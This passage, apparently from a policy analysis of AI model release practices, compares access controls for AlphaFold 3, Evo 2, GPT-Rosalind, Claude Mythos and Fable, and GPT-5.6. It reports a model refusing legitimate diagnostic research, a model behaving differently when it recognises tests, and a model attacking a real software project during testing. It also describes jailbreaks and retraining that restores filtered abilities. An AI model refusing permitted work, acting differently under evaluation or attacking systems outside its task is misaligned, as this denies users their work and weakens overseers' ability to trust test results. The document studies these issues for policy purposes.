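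The developers had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said they had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. The consultation was not an independent test, and the public had to rely on the companies' account of it.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers biosecurity when it decides whether authors may withhold code. But DeepMind said the server balanced access for research against protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, for itself and with pharmaceutical companies.

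The restrictions make more sense as protection for that business than as protection against weapons. A non-commercial licence, like LLaMA's, mainly restricts companies that obey it, so it is not in itself a safety measure. The server did offer some protection, but this came from hosting the model, as with GPT-3, and not from the commercial terms.

DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months, after more than 500 people had signed the letter. In November 2024 it let anyone download the code for non-commercial use and let academics request the weights. The terms also forbid people to use the model's predictions to train a similar model, which protects Google from competitors but does little for biosecurity. By sending out the weights, DeepMind gave up some of the control that the server had provided.

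Others had already started to build their own versions of AlphaFold 3. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* describes a web server from the company Chai Discovery with similar restrictions, an unrestricted partial version from Ligo Biosciences, and a plan by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University for a fully open model. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, withholding its code would have delayed misuse only for a limited time.

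Withholding a model's code would probably delay others less now. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test in which an AI agent has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. An unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, beating the published results in some cases. AlphaFold 3 may be harder to rebuild than those tools, but a developer who withholds code and publishes a detailed paper can no longer count on months of work to stop people from rebuilding the model.

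Anshul Kundaje of Stanford accepted that a company is entitled to keep a valuable model to itself, but argued that it should not then get a peer-reviewed paper, and called the AlphaFold 3 article "an advertisement". *Nature* replied that private companies fund most of the world's research and rarely publish it in journals, so journals should work with them. This is a reasonable argument about how to encourage companies to publish, but it has nothing to do with preventing misuse.

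### Evo 2 and the data left out

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. Evo 2 was trained on the DNA of organisms across the tree of life, and scientists can use it to predict the effects of mutations or write new sequences. Anyone could download the weights, code and training data.

To guard against misuse, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. They also assessed the risks and tested the model before release, with help from a laboratory at Stanford, one of the universities in the project. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, lists Evo 2 as one of the few biology models, apart from the big chatbots, to have had both a risk assessment and tests for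 dangerous abilities.

When data is left out of a model's training, users can't switch off that protection as they could with Stable Diffusion's image filter, because the model never learned the missing material. But they can train the model further on the kind of data that was left out. This takes some skill, but retraining is ordinary work in the field. Epoch AI found that about one in five of the biology models it surveyed started from somebody else's model.

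In 2025, James Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on the kind of virus data its developers had left out. This partly restored the model's ability to make predictions about viruses, including one that was not in the retraining data. The recovered ability was modest, and predicting something about a virus is much easier than designing one that works. Still, the result shows that leaving data out of an open-weight model does more to delay misuse than to prevent it.

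Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues had more success with language models the same year. They removed text about dangerous biology before training, and the resulting models withstood much more retraining than models with other safeguards. The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering may work better against a novice who doesn't know what to look for than against an expert who already has the data.

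Leaving data out also hinders defensive research. A scientist who wants to study how a dangerous virus might evolve, or to design a vaccine against it, needs a model that performs well on such viruses. Evo 2's developers made their model less useful for that work, but they had no obvious commercial reason to do so. Their safety explanation is therefore easier to believe than the same explanation would be for a non-commercial licence.

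### GPT-Rosalind and vetted organisations

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery. It trained the model to answer difficult biology questions that its ordinary products might refuse, then restricted who could use it.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna as well as the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation. OpenAI called the release a research preview, as it had with ChatGPT, but the public could not use GPT-Rosalind.

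OpenAI then widened access in steps. In May it extended access to selected government partners and to developers of defences against biological threats, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In June it opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide. GPT-Rosalind left the preview on 11 September, and published prices took effect on 5 October. On 15 October, six months after drug companies gained access, OpenAI introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories, as announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

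Applicants must show that they do legitimate research with a public benefit, have proper safety oversight and can control who uses the model. For applicants outside government, OpenAI also verifies the business and screens for compliance problems. The approved organisation then decides which of its staff need access.

The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. OpenAI requires customers to guard against insider threats of this kind, and it can investigate suspicious activity and revoke access.

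OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published with the June version, calls vetting the primary safeguard. The model still refuses clearly malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI chose not to give it the automatic monitors that block unsafe answers in real time from its more widely available models. OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards instead, which may be too late if one answer is enough to cause harm.

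OpenAI tested the June version itself and rated it "High" for biological and chemical capability, below the "Critical" level. The model matched or beat GPT-5.5, the general model it was built from, on all but one test in this area. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards. Outside specialists helped write some of the test questions, but the system card describes no independent test of the model before release.

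OpenAI does allow such tests for its general models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its public release. With the separate biology filters turned off, an early version refused only 2% of requests on a test about evading the safety checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The full product, with its filters on, had blocked every request throughout, but SecureBio noted that a provider might turn the filters off for trusted users. GPT-Rosalind's users are in roughly that position, so an independent check of its trained refusals would be especially useful.

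By November, OpenAI had divided access into two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier covers everyday work and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and requires a further review. Neither tier allows customers to put the model into products for outside users. The academic plan covers only laboratories at American universities. It does not include API access, so large automated studies are harder to run.

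Vetting users by organisation and purpose addresses misuse more directly than AlphaFold 3's licence did. It also suits OpenAI commercially, because the company keeps a valuable model private and charges most approved customers to use it. GPT-Rosalind's restrictions probably protect both safety and revenue. But scientists don't get the weights, so the complaint about reproducibility applies to GPT-Rosalind too.

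### How many biology models have safeguards

Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that fewer than 3% of the more than 360 biology models in Epoch AI's database had any safeguards. They counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards. The most capable models, including AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. The figure may include some models whose developers restricted access mainly for commercial reasons.

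Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them, and a risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities for 3%. These figures include large general-purpose chatbots, 95% of which had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

That 1.4% is about 17 models. Roughly 11 of them used safety techniques after the main training, six filtered their training data, and one filtered requests or answers while people used the model. Some used more than one of these methods. Evo 2's precautions were therefore unusual, though retraining can weaken them.

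The survey does not show that the other 98.6% are dangerous. Nearly half the database is tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, and many of these presumably have little potential for misuse. Epoch AI also relied on published papers, so it would have missed precautions that developers did not write about. The share of high-risk models with effective safeguards would be a more useful figure, but the survey did not assess how well safeguards worked.

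### How much to restrict

Supporters of managed access want developers to check who uses the riskiest tools and leave the rest open. Sandbrink suggested considering such checks, along with independent testing before release, for powerful laboratory assistants and design tools. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers should run tests before release and focus them on abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. This approach would spare most academic models, whereas a rule covering every biology model would burden hundreds of university groups to control a few tools.

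Sceptics reply that the evidence of danger is weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that many studies were speculative or used immature methods, and that the models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk. When AlphaFold 3 came out, Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, warned that knowing a molecule's structure does not lead directly to a drug. An attacker trying to develop a weapon would face the same limitation.

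Chatbots have improved a great deal in the two years since that review. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on difficult virology questions, compared with about 22% for experts. This weakens the sceptics' case about chatbots more than their case about design tools. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, says that researchers still lack basic measurements of what specialised biology models can do, although they have several tests for general-purpose models.

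Restrictions also hinder ordinary science. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a comparison in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to research a laboratory technique used in diagnosing infections. Four open-weight models all answered. An expert scored the best of their answers 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. The comparison used one question and one grader, so it is weak evidence of which models are best at biology. But the refusal inconvenienced a scientist without keeping the information from anyone. Vetted access can reduce this problem for scientists whose institutions qualify.

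The best case for restriction is therefore narrow. A developer should test a tool that might help with pandemic pathogens before publishing its weights, and should consider hosting it instead if the tests show a serious risk that existing tools do not already pose. For most other biology models, openness seems worth more than the small amount of safety a vetting system would add.

Governments have found it hard to identify the risky tools. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold based on the computing power used in training, and the threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It would have covered only the largest biology models, and Epoch AI thinks progress in the field depends more on good data than on computing power. OpenAI's tiers match risk more closely, but they are one company's policy, so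 a university that publishes a design tool does not have to follow them.

Sandbrink favoured requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, a safeguard that does not depend on how anyone releases a model. Someone with a dangerous design usually needs such a company to turn it into physical material. But AI can also help people get round screening. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored about 70% on SecureBio's test of this ability. Screeners therefore need to recognise what a sequence might do, even when it does not resemble a known threat. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first organisations to get GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's biodefence programme, is testing the model for this purpose.

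## Claude Mythos: one model for vetted users and one for the public

OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for biology and sold it only to approved organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, also restricted its newest general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. In June Anthropic began releasing newer models in two versions: Claude Fable for the public, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos for vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed.

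### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Claude Mythos widely on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour in case it damaged internal systems. Anthropic had not run such a check on any earlier model. Staff then found that Mythos Preview could, without human help, discover and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

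*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A company that wants to sell a model to programmers can hardly leave programming out of the training data the way Evo 2's developers left out dangerous viruses.

The standard tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview, which solved all 35 challenges from a public hacking benchmark on every attempt, so Anthropic relied more on tests with real software. One used Firefox 147, an outdated version of the web browser. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes and asked it to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The model had five attempts starting from each group, or 250 in all.

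*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 181 working exploits for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

The test was easier than attacking a real Firefox user because it left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed them. It exploited four different flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6. In separate work, it combined four flaws in a web browser to escape the sandbox.

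Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, had the model attack simulated computer networks. It was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, a task the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least a small, poorly defended company from start to finish by itself. But the simulations had no active defenders. The model also failed to complete an attack on simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. It did better when the testers let it process more text, so these results probably understate what an attacker willing to run it for longer could have achieved.

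Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview largely because of the model's skill at hacking. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this decision. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself and the automation of AI research, and judged it low.

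Anthropic also published a full system card for the first time for a model the public could not use. Google, by contrast, had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after launch.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The contracts limited them to defensive security work, such as searching their own products for flaws and testing their own systems by attacking them.

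Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, an average of up to about $2 million for each of some 50 organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic called this release a research preview and, in *Claude Project Glasswing*, a "gated research preview". OpenAI had also called ChatGPT a research preview. Anthropic's preview was a service for banks and technology companies, with a published price. The participants were doing security research on their own software, not studying the model, and they did not get its weights.

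Anthropic monitored how they used it. Its detectors sorted suspicious activity into three categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which almost never have an innocent purpose
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which have some legitimate purposes but could do serious harm
- dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which are usually legitimate

The detectors did not block anything. A defender often has to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, and the request looks the same as an attacker's. Anthropic reasoned that it could let such requests through because it had carefully chosen a small group of users. For a public model with similar capabilities, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones.

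Vetting users was therefore the main safeguard, and it failed within weeks. News organisations reported in April that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview. The model's detectors monitored for misuse but did not block it, so they would not have stopped an intruder. Anthropic could still cut off the intruders' access because it hosted the model.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft blog post about Mythos leaked before the launch because of human error and a badly configured publishing system. The leak gave nobody access to the model, but it was an awkward mistake for Anthropic, which was about to advise others on security.

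### The same model with different safeguards

In April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to offer models of similar ability to everyone once it had better safeguards. It released such a model nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to releasing a public version.

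Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the two versions used the same underlying model at their launch on 9 June. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user was supposed to be told.

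Anthropic at first planned an exception to that last rule. In a narrow set of cases involving the development of advanced AI models, it would alter requests without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours, after many complaints. Hidden changes would have kept outside researchers from knowing whether they were testing the model or the alterations.

Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and accepted that they would flag some harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists had more trouble because Fable 5 initially passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model.

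Organisations already using Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic had recently invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. This is a sensible way to relax safeguards, since vaccine researchers have no particular need for help with hacking.

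Customers of either version paid $10 for each million tokens they sent and $50 for each million the model wrote, which was under half the Mythos Preview rate. Anthropic did not charge vetted users extra to have the safeguards removed, which makes it harder to argue that the restrictions were mainly a way of raising prices. The distillation classifier, however, protects Anthropic from competitors, as Google's terms for AlphaFold 3 protected Google, although it may also stop someone from copying the model's abilities into one without safeguards.

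### The export order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended all access to both models under an export control directive from the US government. Export controls usually restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, but this order cut off American customers as well. Some early users of Mythos Preview kept access to that older model.

According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic had paid outsiders to search for a universal jailbreak, which would make the model behave as though it had no safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner also tried 30 publicly known techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute had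 made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic released Fable 5 despite this finding, which it disclosed on launch day.

The government suspended Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need a jailbreak, while some defenders kept using Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than the Preview at tasks such as writing exploits, so the order left a few organisations with a model almost as capable as the suspended ones. This would make sense if the government worried mainly about how many people had access to the capability, but it did little to reduce what those organisations, or anyone who broke into their accounts, could do.

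Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both available again by 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. The latest members of Project Glasswing, however, came from more than fifteen countries.

With 99% of attempts blocked, an attacker would need about 70 attempts for an even chance of getting through once, if each attempt were independent. But blocked attempts also alert the provider, and Anthropic now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days by default to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use one on a large scale, though it does not expect to prevent them all.

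The suspension is the clearest example so far of the control that hosting gives a developer. The company switched off a commercial product for all its customers, repaired it and switched it back on in less than three weeks. But customers who had begun to rely on the new models, including defenders who had replaced the Preview with Mythos 5, lost them without warning.

### One request, two versions

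Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the two again share the same underlying model (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). A security tester at an electricity company might find a flaw in the company's web server and ask for a working exploit to show managers why they should fix it.

If the tester asks Fable 5.2 for the exploit, a classifier will probably flag the request. In most Claude apps, Opus 4.8 then answers instead, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the tester may still not get the exploit. Fable 5.2 should normally help with less risky parts of the job, such as reviewing the server's code or fixing a flaw the company already knows about.

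To use Mythos 5.2, the tester or the company must apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October the program has had three tiers, which also relax the safeguards on some of Anthropic's ordinary models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | authorised test attacks, writing exploits | authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
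| Who can apply | organisations and individuals | organisations | organisations |
| Maximum users | no default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks | none |

Defense Access would let the tester confirm that the flaw is real. Writing the exploit requires Red Team Access, which the company has to apply for. It names the team's leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provides evidence of its security programme and the team's skills. It must also declare that it does background checks and protects its accounts properly. If Anthropic approves, an administrator gives the tester access, and Mythos 5.2 should write the exploit, though the classifiers may still block some permitted work by mistake.

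The company would need a separate approval before the tester could attack a customer's server, even at the customer's request. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data.

### What the vetting can catch

These checks are much more detailed than Meta's form for LLaMA, and Anthropic can withdraw access later. They also address some routes to unauthorised access. Companies must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. Stolen credentials should therefore stop working fairly soon. However, companies themselves declare that they meet many of these requirements, and those declarations can be wrong.

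Some of the evidence applicants can provide is also getting weaker. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Earning a credit used to require expertise, but a firm could now presumably do it with help from a public model, which can review code for flaws. Anthropic doesn't promise to approve every applicant with the right evidence, so its reviewers may still catch firms that lack the expertise.

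Individuals can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their work. They may also have to take a live selfie. A security researcher writing for the software security website AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked one spring morning and approved that afternoon under an earlier version of the programme, which did not include Mythos. By November the programme also covered Mythos 5.2, a stronger model than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 50 organisations seven months earlier. A freelance researcher could hope for a decision on access in two days.

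That is less reckless than it may sound, because Defense Access doesn't cover writing exploits. But an identity check doesn't show what someone intends, and Yannic Kilcher would have passed one easily. The check probably works best as a deterrent, since people are less likely to commit a crime on an account linked to their passport.

### Testing the model and testing the safeguards

Because both versions use the same model, Anthropic can run most of its tests of dangerous abilities once. It has to run them without Fable's safeguards, which would hide what the model can do. It reports the most sensitive results for Mythos 5.2. In one test, that model rediscovered 89.6% of the known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

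Opus 5.5, which is on general sale and recommended for everyday work, scored 81.3% on the same test with its safeguards off. It therefore had more of this ability than the restricted model Anthropic released in September. A rule that restricted only models called Mythos would soon have left out a more capable model, so it makes sense that the verification programme covers safeguards on several models.

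Outside tests of the underlying model also inform both releases. Epoch AI and METR, which measures what AI systems can do by themselves, tested Mythos Preview before its release. Government organisations and other outside groups looked at its potential for hacking, weapons and manipulation. Testers also have to consider harm the model might do without a malicious user, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July.

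For biology, Anthropic had teams of experts plan difficult projects with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that these results did not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk. He complained, though, that Anthropic had not made clear what result would cross it, and he doubted that the method would reveal a dangerous improvement in advance.

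The model can also recognise tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 had recognised the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credited the company with measuring this but objected that it had barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed as a result. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes both versions look safer than they are.

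Fable needs additional testing because many more people can use it. Anthropic mainly has to find out whether the classifiers stop determined attackers, and the June jailbreak showed that 1,000 hours of searching may not be enough to do so. It also has to measure how often the classifiers obstruct harmless work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. Both can be true if the old classifiers mostly blocked harmless requests, but fewer blocks aren't evidence of safety by themselves.

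The safeguards now seem to reduce performance on ordinary science only slightly. On a test of computational research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks in which the safeguards intervened.

### Did the restrictions help?

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave three examples that developers had already repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. A group of flaws in Linux let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer.

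Willison, an independent programmer, checked the OpenBSD example and found a fix dated 25 March in the project's public records. The surrounding code was about the right age. This confirms only one flaw, not thousands, but it is better evidence than OpenAI could offer in 2019 for the dangers of GPT-2.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody repairs it before an attacker finds it. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, as saying that he was already spending hours a day on reports of flaws found with AI, many of them very good. Anthropic's donations to open-source organisations were meant to help with this work, but they came to only $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits for a model that finds more flaws to repair. In its first announcement, Anthropic gave no total for flaws repaired, but it promised to report on them within 90 days.

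Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026), a digest of opposing views, includes the complaint that the company warned about Mythos for two months and then sold it to anyone with a credit card, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the caution was justified in this case.

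He seems to be right, although the evidence is stronger for some dangers than for others. Mythos Preview clearly found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Whether it could have broken into a well-defended company is less certain, given its results in the tests with up-to-date software. The version that the public could buy with a credit card passes many security questions to a weaker model. OpenAI also restricted its own cybersecurity model to verified defenders in April, which suggests that Anthropic was not alone in its concern, though OpenAI also had commercial reasons.

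Others complained that the public version was too limited. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, replied that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos. A Fable user who is sent back to Opus 5% of the time is still better off than someone who has to use Opus all the time.

The complaint that Anthropic chose the winners is harder to answer. The first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and two of them, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic. The partners could protect their own products first, and the security companies among them could learn to use the model before their smaller competitors. The best defence of the choice is that billions of people depend on the partners' software, so the partners could protect more people than randomly chosen companies could. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*,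 Carvão (2026) called the arrangement a departure from how companies had released such models, though OpenAI had also picked the first users of GPT-3.

The published criteria are fairer than April's invitations because a small firm can now see what it needs and apply. But Anthropic still makes the rules and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. The US government helps review applications only for the Specialized tier. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually take over large security projects of this kind.

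## GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4: limited previews before general sale

Anthropic keeps Mythos for vetted users and sells Fable to the public. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6, its new family of general-purpose models, only until their commercial launch. A small group of partners got the models on 26 June 2026, and the public got them 13 days later. OpenAI staged this release at the request of the US government, whereas it had staged GPT-2's release by its own choice. In the autumn, OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of its next model, Astra, and Google released two of its Gemini 4 models only to selected users.

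### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a few government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, since its export order against Anthropic came after Fable 5 went on sale.

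GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the strongest, followed by the cheaper Terra and Luna. Partners could use them through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but not in ChatGPT. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock service. Others may have had access directly from OpenAI.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information quoted in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also says that the government had to clear customers first. But OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had shared the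 partners' participation with the government. Even if OpenAI only shared the names, it would probably have dropped any customer officials objected to, because it had just seen them force a competitor's product off the market.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, and Altman called the change "bad news". The company argued that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from businesses, developers, foreign partners and people defending computer systems. It accepted a short restriction because it considered this the surest way to release the model widely within weeks.

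During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions. A source told Axios that the administration had then given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July: "No such permission is required or granted". Yet in June, another source had told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to test and approve the model.

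The general release began on 9 July. Prices were the same as in the preview, with Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), free users could use Terra in Codex, while Sol required a paid plan. OpenAI reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity abilities for people and organisations it had verified. Verified individuals had until 1 September to protect their accounts with hardware-backed passkeys or lose the extra access.

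### Government review before release

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for "covered frontier models". Officials had not yet worked out the details when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The decision is based on classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, so it is unclear how a model that was dangerous mainly in biology would qualify.

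A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and officials choose together. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because a general release usually follows the partner stage. A 30-day government review followed by a 13-day preview, the length of GPT-5.6's, would take 43 days.

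Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but have no duty to publish them. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, so if the tests go badly, officials must either persuade the developer to wait or use another power, such as export controls.

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official's explanation that the government does not have to "broadcast" information just because it is unclassified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents on 4 August, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several offices carry out the review. Developers must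 keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access.

The framework excludes open-weight models, even though developers cannot withdraw them after release. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The exclusion could spare developers of open models some delay, but some fear that customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved. Companies that were not at the August meetings could not read the rules.

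*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the process is voluntary in name only. It warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access before an election, or hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the process "de facto licensing". That seems a fair description of what happened in June, when OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional. The framework itself is harder to judge while its text is secret.

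### Astra's restricted abilities

OpenAI took a different approach with Astra, the model behind GPT-6. On 1 September it announced that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). A later OpenAI help page lists GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, in ChatGPT's more expensive plans and its business plans.

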